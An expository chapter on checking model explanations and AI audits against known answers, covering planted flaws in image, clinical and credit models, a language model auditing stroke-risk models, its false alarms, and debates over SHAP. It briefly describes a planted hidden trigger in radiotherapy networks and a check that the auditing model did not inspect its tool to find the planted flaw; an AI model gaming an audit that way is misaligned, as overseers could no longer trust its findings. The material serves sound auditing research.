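The dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit could describe how altered photographs differed, but without a correct list of what each classifier used, nobody could count what the descriptions missed. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a flaw in a model. They give the model to an auditor who does not know what they changed, then compare the auditor's report with their own record. If they also include models with no planted flaw, they can count the auditor's false alarms.

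Researchers can plant a flaw by altering the training data so that the model learns it. Real defects often arise this way, but the model may not learn the flaw, so the researchers have to check that it has. They can also add the flaw to the output of a finished model, which fixes its size and location exactly but gives it sharper edges than training usually would.

### Birds, dogs and a bamboo forest

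In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several defects in image classifiers. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background.

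They then tried 15 attribution methods. LIME and KernelSHAP needed only queries, while the other 13 needed the network's internals. All the methods gave weight to the background. LIME's maps scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP's 0.78 against a target map of the background, on a similarity index where 1 means identical. But that target incorporated an attribution for the background alone. The two methods scored only 0.59 and 0.58 against a plain outline of the background.

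Other defects were harder to see. When 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like the maps from a correctly trained network. Some methods, all of which needed access to the network's internals, gave almost the same maps after the researchers reset the network's upper layers to random values.

In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each classifier's predictions with maps from one of three gradient-based methods. They firmly rejected classifiers that got the breeds wrong, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. The classifier with a background shortcut got a median rating of 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method, and some people still recommended selling it.

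### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

The testers of the bird and dog network knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user has no suspicion. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier $f$ had learned to associate the mark with class $j$, they measured

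$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl[f(x\text{ with the mark})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr].$$

The score for a mark and class $j$ is the share of images that move into class $j$ when someone adds the mark. A score above 0.85 counted as reliance on the shortcut, and a model with scores below 0.1 for every mark and class counted as normal.

An auditor who already suspects the tag can compute this score from label queries alone, as with surgical ink on skin photographs. It is harder for an explanation to lead an auditor to suspect the tag in the first place.

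The attribution methods did poorly at that. They usually highlighted a visible tag when it was in the image, even for classifiers that did not rely on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map had a similarity of 0.71 to a map of the tag alone when the classifier relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A map also cannot highlight a feature that is missing from the image, like the skin grooves in Scanoma's false alarm. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier that had learned to rely on a patch planted in pictures of sheep labeled sheep without the patch as cows, and a saliency map could not show why.

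Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 out of 5 if they had an explanation and 4 if they saw only its predictions. The explanations created some doubt but did not lead people to reject it. With a warning, only the users of TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user defines with example images, so the user has to think of the tag before testing for it.

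Every explanation method in the 2022 tests needed access to the model's internals. The attribution methods use gradients, TCAV uses activity in the hidden layers, and the third type was influence functions, as in the ventilator safety case. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about explanations made by querying a model. They are also disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for comparing explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

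Later work supports the finding about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of cats and dogs with a watermark that was more common on dogs, equally common on both, or absent. Five attribution methods, all of which again relied on the network's internals, highlighted the watermark in test images under all three training conditions. The watermark's presence in an image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while its link with the class during training explained at most 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the classifier at all, produced similar pictures.

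### Twenty-four flawed models and eight clean ones

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, applied the test to medical records and removed access to the models' internals. They used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients with acute ischaemic stroke in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Their models take 25 facts known at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Half the models predict death within six months, and the other half predict death or dependency at six months. Each model outputs a risk, which becomes a classification once a hospital sets a threshold for action.

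For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate step-shaped curve for each feature and a few pairs of features. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 on patients who joined the trial later. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each by adding a function $\delta$ to the model's log-odds $f$:

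$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x),\qquad f(x)=\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted risk for patient $x$. Lowering the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by about 0.37. A patient with a risk of 30 per cent has odds of 0.43, which fall to 0.16, a risk of about 14 per cent.

| Planted flaw | One example | Effect on one patient's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A subgroup's risk is too low | −1 for women who have lost half their field of vision | From 30% to 14% |
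| A risk factor works backwards | Drowsiness lowers risk instead of raising it | From 75% to 25% |
| Risk jumps at an arbitrary point | +1 above age 69 | From 30% to 54% |

For a reversed factor, the added function is $\delta(x)=-2\,(f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}}))$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with the factor at its normal value. Drowsiness added 1.09 to the log-odds in one logistic regression, so subtracting twice that amount left an effect of −1.09. For a patient with a 50 per cent risk when alert, drowsiness raised the risk to 75 per cent in the clean model and lowered it to 25 per cent in the flawed copy.

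OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. It wrote short programs and ran them in a tool that returned the log-odds for any patients it invented. It had no patient records or outcomes. It was asked for a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of relationships that a doctor would not expect, but was not told that anyone had planted a flaw.

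Query access was generous. Each call to the tool could last 60 seconds, long enough to score a large batch of invented patients, and a typical audit took 12 calls and 16 minutes. The instructions also stated the type of model, which a provider might keep secret.

The tool added the flaw, so Astra might have found the answer by inspecting the tool. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages could expose the part of the program containing the flaw, and removed those details from the messages. In the 1,219 calls from the query-only sessions, they found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

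### Surrogates with more than a hundred terms

Liu and Yang scored each surrogate $g$ by how well it reproduced the audited model's log-odds on later patients:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f'(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f'(x_i)-\bar f'\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f'$ is the model's average log-odds. A value of 1 is a perfect match. Astra's surrogates averaged 0.976. An analyst's surrogate, a standard formula that Liu and Yang fitted to each model's outputs on the training patients, averaged 0.959. The typical error was 0.126 for Astra and 0.186 for the analyst, or roughly 3 and 5 percentage points for a patient near 50 per cent risk.

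Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not take in a formula that long at a glance. Astra did worst on the neural networks, with an average $R^2$ of 0.941 and a typical error of 0.269.

For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also ran audits in which Astra could read the weights. The average $R^2$ was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone, which suggests that the weights added little to the description. Because both networks were clean, these audits do not test whether weights help to find flaws.

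High fidelity could hide an error about a small group, as with the applicants over seventy in the earlier example. The analyst's formula had no term for the subgroups planted in the logistic regressions, such as patients with both a visuospatial disorder and the most severe stroke syndrome. But its $R^2$ was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, flawed or clean.

### Finding the flaws

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96 per cent. A report counted as a find if it named the reversed factor, placed the jump close to the right value, or described a group that overlapped enough with the planted one. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent is based on 24 independent cases.

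All three misses involved the same logistic regression, in which a visuospatial disorder lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. Liu and Yang point out that, of the reversed effects, this one had the smallest average size in the clean model. For a patient at 20 per cent risk without the disorder, the clean model would predict 25 per cent with it and the flawed one 16 per cent. But size may not fully explain the misses. Astra found a reversed effect of atrial fibrillation in a neural network every time, although the reversal changed the affected patients' log-odds by only slightly more on average (0.63 against 0.58).

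Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to search for the same three kinds of flaw. It queried the model and used methods close to those described earlier:

1. It tried groups defined by one to three conditions and reported those with predictions far from what their other features implied.
2. It calculated the average effect of each factor on a list of established stroke risks and reported any that lowered the predicted risk.
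3. It looked for sudden jumps in the partial dependence curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke began.

This script found all 24 flaws, including the one that Astra missed. The script had an advantage because its authors knew the kinds of flaw and gave it the list of risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own medical knowledge. They had also improved the search before the audits began, after an earlier version found no planted subgroup in a trial with simulated outcomes. The result still shows that a conventional query-based search can find large flaws of known kinds with few resources.

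### Complaints about clean models

The query-only audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, an average of 10.0 per audit of a flawed model and 17.3 per audit of a clean one. Liu and Yang checked the reports against the models themselves. To pass, a reported subgroup or jump had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25, enough to move a 30 per cent risk to about 35 per cent, and a factor reported as reversed had to lower risk on average. They had expected no more than 10 per cent of the reports to fail. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 655 (60 per cent) failed.

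Many of the failures described something real but small. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted them further:

| Reported problem | Could not check | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in risk | 0 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 43 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 0 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 43 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

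The 409 small jumps all came from the boosted trees and the boosting machines, whose predictions change in steps by design. Their median size was 0.15, which would raise a 30 per cent risk to about 33 per cent. A reviewer might reasonably ignore most of them.

The 164 reports in the last column are more serious, because the program could not find what they described in the model. They make up 15 per cent of the checkable reports, ranging from 9 per cent for jumps to 33 per cent for subgroups and 55 per cent for wrong directions. Wrong-direction claims, in which a model is said to treat a known danger as protective, were the least reliable type and would probably alarm a clinician most. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals, so Astra found almost no others that held on average.

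These figures do not give an exact false-alarm rate, because "clean" means only that Liu and Yang planted no flaws. Models trained on real patient data have their own irregularities, and some of the unplanted problems that passed the check may be worth correcting.

The order of the list helps somewhat. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, Astra put the planted flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those the first item was something the program could not find. Suppose a regulator audits 100 models, of which 10 have a large flaw. At the rates in this study, about 9 audits would correctly put the flaw first, but about 79 audits of clean models would also list a problem. Checking the first problem listed in each audit would reduce the 79 to about 23. These numbers are rough because the study included only eight clean models, but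 they show why a high detection rate is not enough.

Another test also found that sound models were hard to clear. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules. Without calculation tools, Claude identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. Of five sound networks, it cleared two before its budget ran out. It cleared a third only tentatively when pressed for an answer, wrongly judged a fourth to be flawed, and reached no conclusion on the fifth.

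### Unexpected relationships in later patients

Astra also listed relationships that a doctor might not expect, such as two symptoms raising the risk more together than separately. Hospitals might hope to learn something new about strokes from such a list. After combining repeated audits, Liu and Yang had 601 relationships that were not already established, all from the eight clean models. They tested each one against the outcomes of patients who joined the trial after the training period. A relationship held if it had the predicted direction and its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero.

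Only 68 of Astra's 601 relationships (11 per cent) held, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features with random directions. For a standard regression search of the training data, the rate was 28 per cent, but its list was shorter and included only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang first removed every relationship that failed the same test on the training patients, the rates were 33 per cent for Astra and 30 per cent for the regression search. Nearly all of Astra's surviving relationships were also on the regression search's list.

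Astra may have read the models correctly despite these failures, because a flexible model learns some accidental patterns from its training data and an accurate description of the model will include them. Comparing several models may not remove these patterns. In *Computation, not weight access*, an earlier study with simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026) trained three networks on resamples of the same data. All three learned the same interaction between two laboratory tests, although the rule that generated the data had no such interaction. Claims about patients therefore need to be tested on patient data, preferably from new patients.

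### Large flaws of announced kinds

The stroke experiment only partly answers the question about unknown shortcuts. The instructions did not reveal which feature was at fault, but they defined a problem as a wrong direction, a subgroup with unexpected risk or an abrupt step, the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang had planted. They acknowledge that the study does not show what Astra would find without those definitions. Astra also had the names of all 25 inputs and could vary each in turn, whereas the auditor of an X-ray classifier has no list of features that includes "hospital tag".

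The flaws were also large. The jumps and subgroup errors all changed the log-odds by 1, and the subgroups contained 6 to 13 per cent of the training patients. Narrower flaws can go undetected. Nusrat and Nusrat planted a trigger that switched off one rule when the treatment target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, within a range of 80 to 400. In tests with queries alone and up to 150 requests per network, Claude Opus 5.5 found all five of the broad flaws they tried, but only one of three triggers.

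Adding the flaws to finished models may have made them easier to find than flaws learned in training. The earlier study by Liu and Yang provides some evidence that audits can find learned flaws too. One of its networks learned a flaw from biased training labels, which left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six audits, three of which used only queries. But the patients were simulated, and the bias was again large.

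Some evidence suggests that auditors can also find shortcuts they have not named in advance. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the sounds that best explained a classifier's decisions, had audio models describe them, and used a language model to find recurring themes for people to review. They tested this method on data with and without planted correlations and found, for example, a classifier that relied on laughter to detect applause.

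The stroke study also used only one language model and one data set. The trial is public and well studied, so Astra's training data may have included some of its results. This matters more for the unexpected relationships than for the planted flaws, which appear in no published account of the trial.

### Proposing a flaw, then checking it

Liu and Yang recommend using a language model to suggest flaws and a program to check each one on the audited model before a person reads the list. Because Astra had to report every problem in a fixed format, the program could turn each report into queries.

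For a suspected subgroup $G$, the program fits the model's own log-odds with an ordinary additive formula and an extra term for membership of the group:

$$f'(x)\approx\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j+\gamma\,\mathbf 1[x\in G].$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ estimates how far the group's predictions differ from what its members' other features imply. For a suspected reversal, the program changes the factor across many patients and averages the effect. For a jump, it compares the partial dependence just below and just above the reported point. In the stroke study, these checks would have shortened the average list from about 12 problems to between 4 and 5 and kept all 69 correct reports of planted flaws.

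The checks need realistic inputs, though not outcomes. Liu and Yang used the records of the trial's patients, which Astra never saw and an outside auditor might not have. Averages can also hide faults that affect only some patients. In 79 cases, Astra's report failed because the effect it described was absent or too small overall, even though the model showed that effect for at least 5 per cent of patients. An auditor could reduce this problem by repeating the check within the group that the report describes.

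Two other studies combine suggestions from a language model with tests on the classifier. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked a language model to suggest shortcuts in text as small programs that return true or false, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". They kept the patterns that predicted a label in the training data, then edited texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's score changed. For a task that includes spotting contradictions between two sentences, ten patterns predicted a label, and one classifier relied on nine of them and another on six. A pattern pairing "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" was strongly linked to its label, but neither classifier relied on it. On film reviews, where the patterns were mostly ordinary words of praise or criticism, none of the 13 patterns they could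 test passed.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied a similar approach to language models making decisions about loans, jobs and university places. One language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested features that might affect decisions. The researchers then created versions of many applications with and without each feature and counted how often the decision changed in either direction, which requires only label queries. In one case, a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 loan applications.

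They also made the statistical test stricter as the number of suggestions grew. If an auditor tests 100 harmless features at the usual 5 per cent level, about five will appear to matter by chance. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of features keeps the chance of even one such error below 5 per cent. This correction is essential when a language model produces dozens of suggestions per audit.

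No check can catch a flaw that is missing from the language model's suggestions, such as the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder. The script found that flaw in the stroke study, and an auditor with enough queries could run both the script and the language model.

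## Simulated financial data: feature rankings tested against a known answer

Liu and Yang could tell whether an audit was right because they had planted the flaws. Researchers can also get a known answer by simulating the data. They choose a formula, generate outcomes from it, train a model on them, and check whether an explanation of the model recovers the formula. Cickovic and Serafino did this in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. Both work in the Bank's model review and development division.

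They generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights gave the true ranking. In one data set the features were independent. In the other, the median absolute correlation between features was about 0.20 and a minority of pairs were more strongly correlated, a pattern they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. On each data set they trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They repeated this 500 times.

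To compare each ranking with the true one, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. For the top ten features, every method scored close to 1 when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight rose to the top.

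A ranking with a score in that range can still contain a serious mistake. Among ten features, swapping the first and second lowers $\rho$ only to 0.99. Moving the top feature to last place and leaving the other nine in order lowers it to 0.45. That ranking is mostly right, but it puts last the feature that a reviewer most needs to see. $\rho$ also falls when features with almost equal weights swap places, though such swaps hardly matter. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated SHAP runs in which the scores barely changed but the rankings did.

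The experiment also does not show that a correlation of 0.20 is enough to cause the decline in the Bank staff's results. In a linear simulation in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), all the methods compared found the important feature when its correlation with another was 0.2, and some began to undervalue it only at 0.8. *Local MDI+* (2025) found that LIME and a version of SHAP for tree models ranked irrelevant features above relevant ones when features were strongly correlated. The minority of strongly correlated pairs may therefore account for much of the decline.

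### Two ways to leave out a feature

Correlation causes trouble because most explanation methods have to decide what happens to the rest of an input when one feature changes or goes missing. Shapley values depend on $v(S)$, the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known, and there are two common ways to calculate it:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

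The marginal version fills in the unknown features, $\bar S$, with values from anyone in the data, while the conditional version uses values only from people who share the known feature values. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent.

An example model, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8, and the case to explain is $(1,1)$.

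| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Among people with $x_2=1$, the average value of $x_1$ is 0.8, so learning $x_2$ raises the expected score even though the model never uses it. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal Shapley values of 1 and 0. The conditional values are

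$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

The marginal values describe this model correctly, but calculating them requires unrealistic inputs. When the two features are drawn separately, they differ by more than 2 in about 16 per cent of pairs, compared with about 0.16 per cent of real cases. If a classifier behaved well on real cases and erratically elsewhere, its marginal values would mix the two kinds of behaviour. A provider could exploit this, as Rawal and colleagues showed with their decoy features. LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance carry the same risk.

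Conditional values avoid unrealistic inputs, but they attribute 0.4 to $x_2$ even though changing it cannot alter the output. Permutation importance has a similar trade-off. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that shuffling a feature only among records with similar values of the other features largely avoids unrealistic inputs, but makes correlated features look less important than they are. In the example above, with squared error as the loss and $x_1$ plus noise as the true outcome, restricting the shuffling this way lowers the importance of $x_1$ from 2 to 0.72.

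Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values should be conditional or marginal. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat the conditional values as the target and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal values. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into a program. Earning more might change a person's other circumstances, but typing a higher income into one field leaves the other fields unchanged, and marginal values measure the effect of that change to the input. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation, so on this view the approximation was the better choice.

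### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. In one of two experiments testing this, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top features one by one with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. An applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs an explanation that is true to the model.

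The other experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, added up their activity to simulate a drug response, and trained a lasso model to predict it. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, including some that matter. Conditional values spread credit across the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes for further study needs an explanation that is true to the data rather than to one fitted model.

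An assurance claim about how a classifier behaves needs an explanation that is true to the model. Suppose the claim is that a lender's classifier does not use sex. If sex is not an input, its marginal value is correctly zero, but women may still receive worse offers because of other features. Cickovic and Serafino give the example of the Apple Card in 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, even though gender was not an input.

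Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help to reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and conditional values also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Such credit is a useful warning sign but weak evidence of unfairness, since any feature correlated with one the model uses can get it, as $x_2$ did. Showing that women and men with similar repayment prospects get similar limits requires a direct comparison of their limits and repayments.

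### What the simulated rankings measured

Cickovic and Serafino compared each explanation with the formula that generated the data. An explanation method has access only to the fitted model, so their scores combine any error in how the model approximates the formula with any error in how the explanation describes the model.

Suppose the true outcome depends only on $x_1$, but training produces the model $(x_1+x_2)/2$. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the model's outputs have a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$, so it predicts well. An explanation that ranks the features equally would describe the model correctly but score lower in the Bank staff's test. Such cases do occur. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model that made the same predictions and found that SHAP could give them different attributions.

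If a model has learned the true formula, correlation need not disturb the ranking at all. Chen and colleagues show that the marginal Shapley value of feature $i$ in a linear model is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. Correlation does not appear in this expression. The partial dependence curve of a linear model has slope $\beta_i$, and with squared error its permutation importance is $2\beta_i^2$ times the feature's variance, again whatever the correlation. If all the features have the same spread, these three methods therefore recover the true order. A linear regression fitted to 50,000 rows should come close to the true weights unless the noise is very large or some features are near-duplicates.

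Much of the damage therefore probably comes from models that have learned something other than the formula, or that behave differently on unrealistic inputs. Simulation results from Borgonovo and colleagues are consistent with this. Permuting correlated features inflated their importance in a random forest, but left it near the value for independent features in a linear model and a neural network.

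Conditional SHAP would not necessarily score better in the Bank staff's test either. If we add a third, independent feature to the earlier example, so that the model is $x_1+0.3x_3$, the conditional values at $(1,1,1)$ are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The unused $x_2$ then ranks above $x_3$. Cickovic and Serafino describe this error, in which a feature with no weight rises in the ranking.

Their experiment is therefore good evidence against using a single feature ranking to learn what causes loan defaults, but weaker evidence against using one to describe a lender's classifier. A test of the second use would compare explanations of a readable model with the model itself. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an explainable boosting machine on a health survey of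 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack, then compared LIME and KernelSHAP with the model's own feature importances.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement as the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. At 0.87, about 94 per cent of the pairs are in the right order, even though the survey includes closely linked features such as weight and body mass index. LIME stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used, and only about six of its top ten features belonged in the top ten. Part of each method's disagreement may come from different definitions of importance, because the boosting machine has separate terms for pairs of features, while SHAP divides a pair's effect between its two features.

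### Rankings that change after retraining

A ranking of correlated features can change when a provider retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when features are interchangeable, no ranking can match every trained model, stay the same after retraining and order all the features without ties. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. They note that changing only the random seed between training runs of a credit model could change the top feature from income to the debt-to-income ratio.

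Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits using SHAP to look for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. That is too strong for an audit of one deployed classifier, because if two trained models use income differently, different rankings may both be right. The result still means that an assurance case should identify the exact model version the auditor queried, and that the provider should repeat the analysis after retraining. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which makes the ranking stable and leaves interchangeable features tied. This average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a refused applicant was assessed by only one of those models.

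### What a correct attribution can leave out

Even an attribution that is exactly right about the deployed model may not answer a question about how the model behaves near a particular case. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline group of inputs. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP with marginal values has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients.

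The theorem has two main conditions. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions with many bends, as neural networks are. The question must also concern the model's behaviour close to the input, while the baseline includes inputs farther away. Under these conditions, any rule for answering the question from the attributions satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

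Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of reporting it absent when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

Two invented classifiers, C and D, show how this can happen. Both use only income and approve anyone who scores at least 0.6. An applicant earns £40,000. Half the baseline group earns £20,000 and the other half earns £60,000.

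| Income | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £40,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| £42,000 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| £60,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The baseline average is 0.3 for both classifiers, so income gets an attribution of 0.2 from both. A £2,000 rise in income would get the applicant a loan from C but would lower the score from D. The attributions can't show this difference because their calculation doesn't use the score at £42,000, but a single query at that income would show it, even if it returned only the label.

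This is why Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly for that task. Testing how one change affects one applicant's decision takes two queries, or one if the auditor already has the original decision. To estimate how often a £2,000 rise helps applicants, to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs about 385 randomly chosen applicants and 770 queries. Getting within 1 point takes about 19,200 queries.

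Marginal SHAP is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about a particular model. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with the theorem for two reasons. A logistic regression cannot bend as C and D do, and replacing features with their averages moves the applicant towards the baseline, which is the comparison the attributions summarise. The theorem leaves open whether conditional SHAP has the same limitation. It does not apply to LIME, which is neither complete nor linear, but that is no evidence that LIME gives better answers.

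### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on models trained with COMPAS records and German credit data. For a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk labels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which had 20 features.

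Some of this disagreement involves no error. For example, in the model $3x_1+x_2$, where both features average zero, the gradients are 3 and 1, so a small change in $x_1$ has the larger effect. For a person at $(0.1,2)$, the marginal Shapley values are 0.3 and 2, so $x_2$ contributes more to this person's score. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense until someone specifies the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the other choices behind each method.

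Agreement between methods is not strong confirmation either, because they can share a weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP, the only two of the six methods that work just by querying the model, both rely on artificial inputs.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts in their own work. In 86 per cent of the answers, they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. An auditor with query access can do better by resubmitting the application without the bankruptcy or any entries that depend on it.

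### Grouped features and what-if tests

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status. Grouping removes the conflict in the two-feature example. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a single group, the group's Shapley value is 1 under both the marginal and the conditional definition, because nothing outside the group is correlated with it. Aas and colleagues also propose grouping dependent features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) provides some theoretical support for grouping. It proves that single-feature attributions can fail on very simple functions when the data contain just one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for grouped attributions.

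The drawback is that a group's total does not show which of its features the classifier uses, for example whether it uses postcode or ethnicity. Features with different legal or medical standing should stay in separate groups, even if the groups remain somewhat correlated.

More elaborate versions of Shapley values can also handle dependence between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features, which requires knowing how the features influence one another. Cickovic and Serafino consider this impractical for most projects, because few have a reliable causal diagram. Conditional SHAP needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is also difficult and takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

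They also suggest examining how the model's output changes under structured "what if" variations, but leave the details for later work. Such a test can keep related features consistent. For example, a £12,000 interest-free loan over 48 months has a monthly repayment of £250. If the auditor raises the amount to £18,000 but leaves the repayment at £250, the loan would take 72 months to repay, which contradicts the stated 48-month term. The auditor should therefore raise the repayment to £375 as well. The test then measures the effect of asking for a larger loan, a change an applicant could make, but it does not separate the effect of the amount from that of the repayment.

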